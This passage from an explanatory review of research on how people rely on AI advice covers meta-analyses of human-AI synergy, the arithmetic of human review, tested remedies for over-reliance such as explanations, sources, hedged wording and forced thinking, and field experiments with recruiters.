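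That result is weaker than it sounds. The estimated effect of warmth on agreement with correct answers was almost as large and narrowly missed statistical significance, so warmth may make people agree more whether the chatbot is right or wrong. Warmth also did not measurably reduce accuracy when the chatbot was wrong. With four options, people who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still pick another wrong one.

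*Chat but Verify*, by Mengqi Liao and Sundar, found that people rated an AI health assistant as more credible when it was more conversational, even though the information it gave was false. The researchers told 477 people that they were helping to test a new assistant. Each participant sent it one question from a list and received misinformation, such as a claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. The replies varied in how conversational they were.

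Liao and Sundar explain this through the "negative machine heuristic", the belief that machines are mechanical, cannot make subjective judgements and do not detect emotions. Conversation weakened this belief and so made people less sceptical. If this explanation is right, people used the chatbot's style to estimate its accuracy, but they also trusted it for seemingly human qualities, such as detecting emotions, that would not help it judge a claim about ginger and cancer.

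The experiment also tested ways to restore scepticism. Some participants saw a small icon warning that the information might be wrong, some had to click a button to verify it before continuing, some could click such a button if they wished, and the rest had neither. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, reports that the icon alone did not help. Trust fell only among people who clicked, and nearly half of those with a choice did so. People who chose to click may have been more sceptical to begin with, but this cannot explain an effect among those who had to. The researchers measured how credible the information seemed, so we do not know whether anyone would have acted on it.

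### Which explanations conflict?

The attentional account treats failing to check as a lapse, while the cost-benefit account treats it as a choice. If it is a choice, paying people more should make them check more, as it did with the mazes. If it is a lapse, wanting to check will not be enough. Both accounts may be right about the situations they came from, since the maze participants had only one task and Skitka's students had several. The accounts can also overlap, because looking at a gauge means looking away from the target, a drawback people can weigh when deciding whether to check. One way to test between them would be to pay students like Skitka's for every unannounced event they caught. If attention is the limit, they should catch more events only by getting worse at following the target.

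Misjudging the system is compatible with the cost-benefit account, because a person can reason sensibly about whether to check but start from a wrong estimate of the system's accuracy. Shaw and Nave's participants, who had good reason to expect correct answers from GPT-4o, may have done this. A friendly style could also make people think a chatbot is more accurate. If so, they should check a friendly chatbot less often. Yazan and colleagues found no measurable difference in how often people checked the two versions, but their estimates were too imprecise to rule one out. Friendliness might matter most later, when someone has found a source that conflicts with the chatbot and has to decide which to believe.

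All four mechanisms could have affected the lawyers who submitted the invented citations. They may have been busy with the rest of the brief, put off by the work of looking up six cases, mistaken about what a language model does, and reassured by citations that looked real. A link to a legal database would have made checking easier, but a lawyer already sure that the cases existed would have had no reason to click it.

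## Do people with AI do better than people or AI alone?

People who accept some of an AI's mistakes can still do better with it than without it. The person in the earlier worked example got 70 of 100 questions right alone and 79 with an AI. This improvement over working alone is called human augmentation. Human-AI synergy also requires the person with AI to do better than the AI alone, which did not happen here because the AI would have scored 80 by itself.

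It is easy to find augmentation without synergy when the AI is better than the person. Suppose the person cannot tell when the AI is right and simply follows it in a random share of cases. Their expected accuracy is then

H + f × (A − H)

where H is the person's own accuracy, A is the AI's, and f is the share of cases in which the person follows it. If H is 55%, A is 75% and f is one half, the person will score 65%. They have gained ten points without any skill at judging the AI's answers. However, random following can never take them above 75%. For that, they have to keep their own answers mostly when those answers are right.

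### The 2024 meta-analysis

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments that appeared between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone, and people with AI. To compare results across tasks, the researchers used Hedges' g, a version of Cohen's d corrected for small samples. It gives the difference between two averages in standard deviations, so on a test with a standard deviation of ten points, a g of 0.64 is a difference of 6.4 points.

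People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). In MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, Malone said this was the team's most surprising finding, because many people would have expected the combination to do much better.

People with AI did slightly better on average than AI alone (g = 0.30), though the confidence interval includes zero. For the figure of −0.23, Vaccaro and colleagues compared the combination with whichever did better alone in each experiment, which was sometimes the AI and sometimes the people. A hospital could match that standard only if it already knew whether its doctors or its AI system did better alone. Vaccaro told MIT Sloan that organisations often struggle with this because they overestimate the systems they have.

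| | Results | Compared with the better of the two alone (synergy) | Compared with people alone (augmentation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All experiments | 370 | −0.23 | 0.64 |
| Making decisions | 336 | −0.27 | 0.65 |
| Creating content | 34 | 0.19 | 0.52 |
| AI better alone | 249 | −0.54 | 0.74 |
| People better alone | 121 | 0.46 | 0.40 |

The last two rows show the largest difference. People gained most from working with an AI that was better than they were, but together they still did much worse than the AI alone. When people were better than the AI, synergy and augmentation both compare people using AI with people alone, so the two figures differ only because of how the statistical model pools the data.

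Decisions here include choosing between options and estimating a number, while creating content means producing open-ended responses such as text or images. The estimate for creating content is positive, but its interval includes zero. The difference between the estimates for creating and deciding is statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work combines parts that need human insight with routine parts that an AI can fill in.

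A simpler explanation may be that the AI was probably weaker than the people in much of the creative work, because people with AI beat AI alone by much more in creative tasks (g = 1.07) than in decisions (g = 0.22). Creative tasks would then show good results for the same reason as the bottom row of the table, and the advantage could disappear as AI gets better at them.

### Hotel reviews and bird images

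Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the split with two tasks from *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023). The tasks used the same interface, and the AI was equally accurate in both.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

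Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust the AI. The formula above fits this idea. People scored 69% on the hotel reviews, which they could have done by following the AI in a random 78% of cases, without any ability to recognise its mistakes. On the birds, following the AI at random would have given them between 73% and 81%, so to reach 90% they must have followed it in the right cases.

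However, they had help with this. Cabrera and colleagues simulated an AI that got 22 of 30 items right, and they told participants that it was 90% accurate. Seven of its eight mistakes were among ten items of two particular kinds, such as pictures of two similar woodpeckers. Some participants saw a warning beside each of these ten items about how often the AI got that kind wrong. The 69% and 90% appear to come from this group, because the intervals reported for it centre on gains of 14 and 8 points over people without AI.

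The people who scored 90% on the birds had been warned about the AI's weaknesses, so they did not have to work them out for themselves. Participants who had the AI but no warnings did worse on the woodpeckers than people who had no AI. Without the warnings, the AI did not significantly raise overall accuracy in either task.

The same warnings make the hotel result look worse. A review is either genuine or fake, so if the AI is right only 20% of the time about a certain kind of review, it is best to give the opposite answer. Someone who did this on the ten items with warnings, and followed the AI on the other 20, would have got 26 of 30 right (87%) without reading any reviews. Cabrera and colleagues think participants did not know what to do with the warnings.

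In a third task, classifying satellite images, people alone scored about 90%, much better than the AI, and working with it made no significant difference. There was little room for improvement, and with only about 25 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a small gain. Still, this result is a reason not to assume synergy whenever people are better than the AI.

### Learning from feedback

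In ordinary use, people rarely see a warning about the kinds of question an AI gets wrong, so they have to learn its weaknesses from experience. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, argue that most of the experiments in the meta-analysis gave people no chance to do so. They reviewed its 74 papers and found that a typical study had one session, 30 cases and no practice. Participants received feedback on outcomes in only ten of the papers, usually by seeing the correct answer after each case.

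When participants saw the AI's explanations but got no feedback, people working with AI did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.31, interval −0.48 to −0.11). With both explanations and feedback, the estimate was positive (g = 0.30), but its interval, −0.18 to 0.48, includes zero. Among studies without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

Berger and colleagues suggest that explanations help mainly when people can find out whether the AI was right and so learn when to rely on it. The quiz players described earlier, who heard the correct answers as they played, got much better at choosing between two AI systems that disagreed.

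This is only a correlation, because none of the studies tested the effect of feedback by giving it to some participants and not others. It is also fragile. The positive estimate rests on 24 results from only four papers, so anything else those papers had in common could explain it. Berger and colleagues checked 12 other characteristics of the studies one at a time and found that the direction of the effects stayed the same, but this is only mildly reassuring with so few papers.

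Feedback can also mislead people. Many of Dietvorst's participants saw a model's errors and abandoned it for their own worse forecasts. Seeing a few errors may put someone off an AI without showing them where it is strong. Berger and colleagues add that people learn little from slow or unreliable feedback, which is often the only kind available at work. A doctor may wait months to find out whether a diagnosis was right, or never find out.

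The argument does weaken one conclusion from the meta-analysis. Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations made no measurable difference to synergy and proposed that researchers pay less attention to them. If most participants could not learn which explanations to believe, and often lacked the information to tell when to follow the AI, the experiments were a poor test of how much explanations can help experienced users.

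### Do the results hold for newer models?

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that the 2024 meta-analysis mostly covers systems that predate strong language models. Synergy in the meta-analysis also seemed to improve over time, from −0.56 in papers from 2020 to 0.11 in papers from 2023. So it was reasonable to hope that people would do better with newer AI.

So far, people with AI have not outperformed the better of people alone and AI alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated an earlier review for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers. The agents collected 1,955 results from 420 papers, with almost no overlap with the earlier set. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18).

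The estimate for synergy uses only 171 of those results, because most researchers never tested the AI alone. Leaving out eight unusual experiments shrinks it to −0.20. In both meta-analyses, gains over unaided people were larger in smaller experiments. This can happen when disappointing results go unpublished, so the figures for augmentation may be too high. The update includes only peer-reviewed papers, so it probably contains few experiments with the latest models.

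Individual experiments with language models show the same pattern. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* describes a 2024 trial in which doctors had a median score of 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 92%. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices hard biology problems and, in some cases, many hours to solve them. Novices with access to leading models from 2025 were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, but the models often did better on their own. Most participants in the written tasks were paid by the hour with no bonus for correct answers, so they may not have tried very hard to use the models well.

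Results from medicine are less settled. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found only ten eligible studies of clinicians working with language models. Clinicians using a model did not always do better than the model alone, and the estimates were too imprecise to support firmer conclusions.

The advantage for creative work looks less secure than it did in 2024. In the update, people alone and AI alone performed about equally well on creative tasks, and Vaccaro and colleagues do not list task type among the factors associated with synergy. In *Measuring Human-AI and AI-AI Teams in Multi-turn Layout Creation* (2026), people who worked with a model matched a target layout less closely than pairs of models did. Most of the gap came from the proportions of individual elements, which may be hard to describe in words. Matching a target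 takes little creativity, so people may still add more when they have to decide what to make.

The gap between augmentation and synergy therefore seems to hold for generative AI, but the effect sizes and the benefit for creative work may not. Whether the person or the AI is better alone probably matters more now than it did in 2024. As models improve, AI alone will do better than people alone on more tasks, and in the older experiments people made the results worse on such tasks.

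### What does a human check add?

Suppose an AI is better than the person who reviews its answers. The reviewer will correct some of its mistakes but will also change some right answers to wrong ones. The review raises accuracy only if

e × c > (1 − e) × s

where e is the share of the AI's answers that are wrong, c is the share of those that the reviewer corrects, and s is the share of right answers that the reviewer spoils.

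If the AI is wrong 10% of the time and the reviewer corrects half of its mistakes, the reviewer can wrongly change about one in 18 of its right answers before the review does more harm than good. If the AI is wrong only 1% of the time, the limit is about one in 200. A reviewer who improved the first system's results could easily make the second's worse without getting any worse at reviewing.

Human reviewers may well get worse at catching an AI's errors as the AI improves. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that a more accurate AI makes errors more rarely, and that human inspectors miss a disproportionate share of rare targets. This is Bainbridge's problem of asking operators to supervise a system that does the job better than they do.

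*Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) describes a lie-detection experiment in which people with AI did worse than the AI alone. The model was 90% accurate, but people who saw its predictions, along with information about its accuracy and confidence, were only 76% accurate. They must have contradicted at least 14 correct predictions in every 100, and more if they corrected any of the model's mistakes. This was under-reliance, which a warning against trusting AI too much would probably have made worse.

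A person can still help by reviewing only the cases the AI is likely to get wrong. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this at Google DeepMind by having people and an AI checker judge whether 1,918 sentences written by the company's Gemini models were accurate. The checker judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, and individual people 75.1%. The researchers ran the checker 50 times on each sentence and treated the level of agreement between the runs as its confidence.

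They then gave people the 280 sentences on which confidence was lowest. The checker was right about only 60.5% of these, while the majority vote of several people was right about 71.3%. Using the people's answers for these sentences and the checker's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. When people could also see the web evidence that the checker had found, but not its verdict, it was 91.3%.

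The gain from showing evidence may be smaller than it looks, because Jain and colleagues collected the assisted ratings after the unassisted ones, when some participants had already practised the task. In a third round, people without assistance had improved enough to bring the combined accuracy to 90.3%, and the evidence no longer helped. Showing the checker's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made people less accurate than they were without it. Assistance that helps beginners may therefore make more experienced people less accurate.

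When people review only the cases the AI is unsure about, they also miss the mistakes it makes confidently. Judging from the figures, the checker made about 236 mistakes, and about 125 of those were in sentences that nobody reviewed, so more careful reviewers could not have caught those 125.

Vaccaro and colleagues found three experiments in their 2024 set that divided the work in other ways. In one, physical therapists corrected specific features in an AI's analysis of a patient, and the AI then made the assessment. Together they were 93% accurate, compared with 75% for the therapists alone and 87% for the AI alone. In another, a model classified some images itself and passed on those that it expected a person to judge better. This combination also did better than either the person or the model alone. In the third, people edited summaries drafted by an AI, and the results scored slightly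 lower (5.5 out of 7) than summaries people wrote themselves (5.8). The 2026 update also found more synergy where people and AI did different parts of a task, but this is another correlation.

Keeping a person involved may be worthwhile even when it lowers average accuracy. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that in radiology or bail decisions, a few rare errors may do far more harm than the rest. A radiologist who orders five unnecessary scans but catches one tumour that the AI missed has lowered the accuracy score but probably helped the patients. Most of the experiments could not detect this benefit because they counted every error equally. They also provide little evidence on whether radiologists would catch the tumour, which is uncertain because inspectors tend to miss rare errors.

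## What reduces over-reliance?

Many remedies for over-reliance make people follow an AI's advice less often, whether it is right or wrong. In the extreme case, hiding the advice from a radiologist prevents her from accepting any of the AI's mistakes, but she also loses the advice that is right. People need better discrimination, the ability to tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones.

A remedy that mostly lowers reliance can still be worthwhile if the AI is wrong often enough. If the AI is right half the time, the remedy only has to raise people's accuracy when the AI is wrong by more than it lowers their accuracy when the AI is right. If the AI is right 90% of the time, the gain has to be more than nine times as large as the loss. Experimenters usually make their AI wrong much more often than that, so a remedy that looks useful in an experiment may do harm where the AI is more accurate.

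### Explanations

Researchers hoped that explanations would help people notice when the AI's reasons made no sense. In early experiments, people who saw an AI's answers with explanations did better than people working alone, which seemed to support this. But Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI in those experiments was much better at the task than the people. Anything that persuaded people to follow the AI more often would therefore have improved their scores. In one experiment on fake hotel reviews, people scored 51% alone, the AI scored 87%, and people with the AI scored 75%.

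Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer the law school admission questions that Guo and colleagues later reanalysed. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its answer and its confidence. Some also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in the review or a short argument for the answer.

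The explanations did not measurably improve accuracy overall. On the beer reviews, people scored 89% when they saw only the AI's confidence and 88% when they also saw the words behind its answer. For beer reviews and law school questions, explanations tended to raise accuracy when the AI was right and lower it when the AI was wrong. Book reviews were a partial exception, since explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people found those reviews easy, so they may have noticed the AI's mistakes and learned to ignore it.

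Bansal and colleagues also tried giving arguments for two different answers whenever the AI's confidence was low. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases but were no more accurate overall, perhaps because doubting an answer did not help them find a better one. Explanations written by a human expert did no better. Participants learned after every question whether they had been right, so a lack of feedback cannot explain these results.

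To explain this, two members of the team later argued in *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) that an explanation improves decisions only if it makes the answer easier to verify. Suppose an AI says that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted encyclopaedia that says so. The reader can check the answer by reading one sentence. If the AI instead calls a film review positive and highlights the praise for the special effects, the reader still has to finish the review to find out that the reviewer thought the film was terrible. The highlighted words may accurately show how the AI reached its answer, but they do not show whether the answer is right.

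Fok and Weld compare verifiable explanations to a class of mathematical problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. The mazes in the experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues are like this, although checking a route doesn't always settle the question. If the question is whether a maze has any way out, a valid route proves that it does, but a route that goes through a wall leaves open whether another route exists.

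In their table of 29 experimental tasks, Fok and Weld classify the explanations in five as verifiable. In all five, people working with the AI did better than either the people or the AI alone. This happened in only three of the other 24 tasks, and in those three people did just as well without the explanations. But Fok and Weld already knew the results when they made this classification, and whether an explanation "enables verification" is partly a matter of judgement. The maze experiments are better evidence, because the researchers varied how easy the explanation was to check.

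A language model can also write text meant to help people check AI output. *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a Microsoft review of about 50 papers by Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, describes an experiment in which people found 50% more mistakes in a model's summaries when the model also wrote critiques of them. In another experiment, people given background facts agreed with 47% of an AI's wrong answers, compared with 61% for people without them. These figures cover only the AI's mistakes, so they do not show whether people also rejected more of its correct work. The background facts also made people more confident in their own judgement, even when the facts were false.

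### Sources and contradictions

Links to sources are a more familiar way to help people check answers. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people eight yes-or-no questions each, with answers from a fictional chatbot. Half of the answers were wrong. Some answers came with an explanation, some with three links, some with both and some with neither. Participants could open the links but were asked not to do their own searches.

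The researchers had picked questions that fewer than half of people got right without help, so the wrong answers often looked more plausible than the right ones. The last column below gives an estimate, based on the results, of how many questions people would get right if they behaved the same way with a chatbot that was 90% accurate.

| What came with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Correct answers in the experiment | Correct answers if Theta were 90% accurate |
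|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% | 45% | 63% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% | 48% | 72% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% | 53% | 69% |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% | 52% | 74% |

Explanations made people agree more with both right and wrong answers. Sources made them agree more with right answers and less with wrong ones. But if the chatbot were right more than about 75% of the time, people would get more questions right with explanations alone than with sources alone, because the extra right answers they accepted would outnumber the extra wrong ones. Adding sources to an explanation helped whether the answer was right or wrong, so it would be an improvement at any error rate.

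When Theta was wrong and gave no explanation, people took longer to answer a question with sources (1.39 minutes) than without (0.89 minutes). Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, those who opened a link got 37% of the questions right, compared with 24% for those who had links but did not open them. The people who opened links may have been more careful to begin with, and they still got most of these questions wrong. The links in this experiment were real, relevant and mostly accurate. A link that does not support the chatbot's claim could make a false answer more convincing to the many users who never open it.

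Some of Theta's explanations contradicted its answers. For example, it answered that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. People agreed with wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contained a contradiction and 83% of the time when it was consistent. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could find and highlight contradictions. The evidence is thin, because the contradictions arose by chance in only three explanations, all for wrong answers. A muddled explanation might also put people off a right answer.

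### Saying "I'm not sure"

A chatbot can also warn people by expressing doubt. In *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered yes-or-no medical questions, and most of the participants used a fictional AI search engine that was right half the time. For some participants, half of the AI's answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but". These people agreed with the AI less often and got more questions right than people who saw no such phrases. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

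The rise in accuracy suggests that participants were better at telling the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. The questions were yes-or-no and the AI was right half the time, so a general drop in agreement would have lost as many correct answers as it gained. The phrases didn't show which answers were wrong, because the researchers added them to right and wrong answers alike. But participants could consult other sources, and the expressions of doubt may have prompted them to do so. According to Passi and colleagues, such expressions may also make people take longer and have less confidence in the system.

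The wording of an answer can greatly change how much people rely on it. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, a 2024 study, the share of people who relied on an answer ranged from 4% for answers beginning "I'm not sure, maybe it's" to 96% for those beginning "I am certain it's". If a model uses these phrases regardless of its accuracy, people will reject good answers and accept bad ones. The wording helps only if it matches the model's actual confidence, as it did in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues.

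Another approach is to highlight words to which the model assigned a low probability. Passi and colleagues describe an experiment in which this more than doubled people's accuracy when they used a chatbot to research cars, especially where the chatbot was wrong. But in a test with programmers, highlighting improbable code did not help, while highlighting code they were likely to need to edit helped them finish faster and write better code. An improbable word is not necessarily a doubtful claim, because a model can split its probability between two synonyms and assign a high probability to a false date.

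### Making people think first

Explanations, sources and warnings do little to help people who ignore them. A cognitive forcing function interrupts people when they are making a decision, to make them think. The idea comes from fields such as medicine, where doctors may use a checklist or pause before settling on a diagnosis.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three ways of delaying an AI's suggestions in a study of 199 people. Participants saw pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that contained less. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient to replace in 75% of cases. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately, with or without a statement of its confidence. Others had to make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or click a button to see it.

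| Choosing which ingredient to remove | No AI | AI with immediate explanation | AI with forced thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Correct over all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forced thinking clearly reduced over-reliance, and its three versions did not differ significantly from one another. But on the meals where the AI was wrong, people who were forced to think still did much worse than people without AI. Accuracy over all the meals hardly changed. Since the AI was wrong about a quarter of the time, the averages imply that forced thinking lowered accuracy from roughly 72% to 67% on the meals where the AI was right.

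A gain of 19 points for a loss of about five suggests that people got better at telling good AI advice from bad. With an AI that is right 75% of the time, the gain and loss nearly cancel out. With one that is right 90% of the time, they would lower overall accuracy by two or three points. This is a rough calculation from averages, and the real loss could be smaller or larger, but it shows that a remedy can reduce over-reliance considerably without improving decisions.

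People also found the forced-thinking versions more complex. They tended to handle the AI's errors best with the designs they trusted and liked least.

Buçinca and colleagues then divided participants by how much they said they enjoyed effortful thinking. Among those who enjoyed it more, forced thinking cut over-reliance from 77% to 57%. Among the others, it fell from 50% to 37%, a difference that could be due to chance. Both groups became better at finding the right ingredient when the AI was wrong, but only the first group became better at the whole task, which included finding the best replacement. Trust in the AI and liking for it also fell significantly only in the first group. The researchers suggest that stricter measures might help people who enjoy effortful thinking less, since they did not seem to mind being made to think, but they did not test this.

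### Warnings and training

Telling users in advance what an AI cannot do takes less time than interrupting every decision. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tested this approach with 418 members of the British public in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*. Participants saw 15 pictures of skin lesions, each with a model's estimate of whether it was melanoma, a score for how reliable the estimate was, and a map of the areas that had influenced it. Beforehand, one group saw no examples, while three others saw examples of confident predictions, unconfident ones or both. A fifth group also learned that rotating, blurring or brightening a picture of the same lesion could change the prediction.

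Learning about these limits slightly changed how much people trusted individual predictions, compared with seeing no examples. It had no clear effect on their scores on a general trust questionnaire after the researchers controlled for differences such as prior tendency to trust AI. Whether the examples showed the model at its best or its worst made no measurable difference.

Calibration was much more strongly associated with which lesions people saw than with the introduction. Ventura and colleagues conclude from this that experience matters more than advance information. That seems too strong, because they measured calibration as the gap between a person's trust and the model's accuracy on the lesions that person saw. The gap would have varied with the lesions even if everyone had given the same trust rating. Calibration did not improve over the 15 cases, but participants were never told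 which predictions were right, so they had little to learn from.

The experiment measured ratings rather than decisions, so it cannot show whether the warning would have stopped anyone from following a wrong prediction. A general warning also has the drawback of applying equally to correct predictions. Cabrera and colleagues' warnings about similar-looking woodpeckers were more useful because they identified which pictures the AI tended to get wrong.

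Training that teaches people only that AI makes mistakes has the same difficulty as a general warning. Training did not prevent automation bias in the research that Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed, and a little knowledge of AI may even increase over-reliance. Buçinca and colleagues cite research in medicine suggesting that teaching clinicians about reasoning errors improves diagnosis less than interrupting them when they decide. Training could still help if people practise on a particular system and find out when it was wrong, as the quiz teams did.

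### Testing several remedies together

Remedies tested in different experiments are hard to compare. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) tested three with the same tasks and 400 people. Participants answered two law school admission questions and estimated the number of beans or sweets in two jars. They then saw advice from GPT-4o, which the researchers had arranged to be good or bad, and could change their answers.

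One group saw ordinary advice. A second saw the same advice followed by a one-sentence reminder to verify it. A third saw improbable words highlighted in red or pink. A fourth received the reasoning without the final answer, which they had to work out for themselves. The table gives the results for the law school questions, leaving out cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start.

| Type of advice | Switched to correct advice | Switched to wrong advice |
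|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66% | 56% |
| With a reminder to verify | 71% | 44% |
| With improbable words highlighted | 52% | 38% |
| Without the final answer | 58% | 37% |

Highlighting and leaving out the answer reduced over-reliance the most, but people also seemed to use less of the good advice. Only the reminder significantly improved the ratio between the two columns. None of the remedies significantly changed how many questions people got right in the end.

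The reminder's success is surprising, since people saw the same reminder with good and bad advice, and the warning icon on Liao and Sundar's health chatbot did not help. The result may be a fluke, because it only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.04), it came from two questions, and the researchers made a dozen such comparisons. The reminder did not significantly improve the ratio for the jars. Bo and colleagues also warn that people may learn to ignore a message that never changes, as they do with frequent false alarms.

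The jar experiment is the clearest example of a remedy that lowers reliance without helping people tell good advice from bad. Leaving the final number out of the advice reduced the share of people who moved towards it at all from 91% to 67% when the advice was helpful, and from 85% to 57% when it was not. Many people apparently decided that working out the number themselves was not worth the effort, as the cost-benefit account would predict.

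Everyone in this experiment had to answer before seeing the advice, which itself forces people to think. The remedies might have had larger effects on people who go straight to the chatbot, because they over-rely on it more to begin with.

### Friction and what people want

People rated GPT-4o's advice as less helpful with any of the three remedies than with none. Highlighting also made them think the advice was less accurate, and leaving out the final answer made them take much longer. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), too much disruption can overload people and make them perform worse. A company that adds friction to its chatbot therefore risks annoying users without improving their decisions.

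Users' preferences can also shape the models. In the experiment with Theta, people rated how well wrong answers were justified at 5.4 out of 7 when the answers came with an explanation and sources, and at 3.9 when they came with sources alone. Yet people caught more of the errors when they had only the sources. Kim and colleagues suggest that chatbots explain their answers by default because developers train them on people's preferences, and people prefer longer answers. If so, training a model on users' preferences can also make users more likely to rely on its wrong answers.

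Companies have a reason to care about over-reliance. Passi and colleagues point out that people who misjudge what a system can do may eventually lose trust in it and abandon the product. But users notice every delay or extra click, and they benefit only when the AI is wrong and the interruption helps them realise it. Ibrahim and colleagues note that an interface without such friction can itself give users the impression that checking is unnecessary.

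As a compromise, Buçinca and colleagues propose interrupting people only in the small share of cases where the system predicts that this will improve the decision. This would be much less annoying, and people would still get most good advice without interruption. But the system would have to identify its doubtful answers, and the newer chatbots that got the question about the Toyota Aygo wrong gave no indication of doubt. Users accustomed to interruptions might reasonably take the lack of one as a sign that such an answer was safe to accept.

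## What happens when organisations put AI into people's work?

Employers largely decide how easy it is for employees to check an AI's answers. They set daily caseloads, choose what to pay for, and decide who is responsible for mistakes. Most of the experiments described so far left these things out. For example, a participant who accepted a chatbot's wrong answer about a film had no backlog to get through and no supervisor who would ask about the mistake later.

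In *Human trust in artificial intelligence* (2020), Ella Glikson and Anita Woolley reviewed two decades of research on trust in robots, in virtual agents such as chatbots, and in AI embedded in other software, where users may not notice it. They found that trust depends partly on how reliable a system is and how well people can see how it works. But they warned that much of the evidence came from short, small experiments, and that trust may develop differently over a longer period with more at stake.

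Organisation researchers use two main methods to study AI in more realistic conditions. In field experiments, they randomly choose which professionals get AI for tasks similar to their usual work. In fieldwork, they spend months watching people work and interviewing them.

### Recruiters with better and worse AI

Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, investigated whether an AI can be so good that the people using it make worse decisions. He started with a simple model in which a recruiter can either follow the AI's prediction or make an effort to find the right answer. Suppose the effort is worthwhile only when the prediction has more than a 20% chance of being wrong. The recruiter is always right with a useless AI, because they always make the effort, and with a perfect AI, because they don't need to. But if each prediction has a 10% chance of being wrong, the recruiter follows it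 and is wrong one time in ten, which is worse than with the useless AI.

This result depends on the assumption that a recruiter who makes the effort always finds the right answer. Under that assumption, distrusting the AI never does harm in the model.

To test the idea, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters through an online freelancing platform. Each had an hour to judge 44 applications for a software engineering job, choosing whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. He built the applications from an international survey of adult skills that included a maths test, so he knew how good each applicant was at maths. The recruiters earned their usual hourly rate, about $40 on average, plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

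He randomly assigned the recruiters to work without AI or with one of three AI systems, and told those with AI how accurate theirs was. They judged the first four applications without AI and the next eight with it, learning after each one whether they had been right. The results below come from the last 32 applications, on which they got no feedback. The estimates adjust for differences between recruiters and leave out 19 people who failed an attention check.

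| AI system | Followed the AI | Correct decisions | Time per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72% | 20 seconds |
| Right 75% of the time | 53% | 75% | 30 seconds |
| Right 85% of the time | 74% | 74% | 19 seconds |
| Always right | 85% | 85% | 19 seconds |

Recruiters with the better of the two imperfect systems spent about as long on each application as recruiters with no AI. Those with the worse system took much longer, by about ten seconds. Dell'Acqua describes the recruiters with the better system as falling asleep at the wheel. But those with the worse system often disagreed with it, and may have taken longer because they needed time to decide which judgement was right. The two AI groups did not differ significantly in how often they clicked to open parts of an application, a second measure of effort.

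The evidence on accuracy is weaker. The gap between 75% and 74% could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52). Dell'Acqua's claim that the worse AI led to better decisions rests on a score from 1 to 10 that also counted how confident recruiters were in each decision. Recruiters with the worse AI averaged about 7.4 on this score and those with the better AI about 7.2, a difference of borderline statistical significance.

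Collins (2024) points out in *Human-AI collaboration* that the better AI would have got 85% of the decisions right by itself, about ten percentage points more than the recruiters who used it. They rejected 26 of every 100 recommendations, although only 15 were wrong. Recruiters with the perfect AI knew that it was right more than 99% of the time, but they still rejected 15% of its recommendations, and every rejection was a mistake. In this experiment, under-reliance harmed results more than inattention did.

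Collins also notes that the instructions described the two imperfect systems in different words as well as different percentages. One had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the other had performed "well" and made "some". We therefore cannot tell whether recruiters responded to the percentages or the wording. He doubts that a repeat of the experiment would find the difference in accuracy, but thinks it more likely to find the difference in time.

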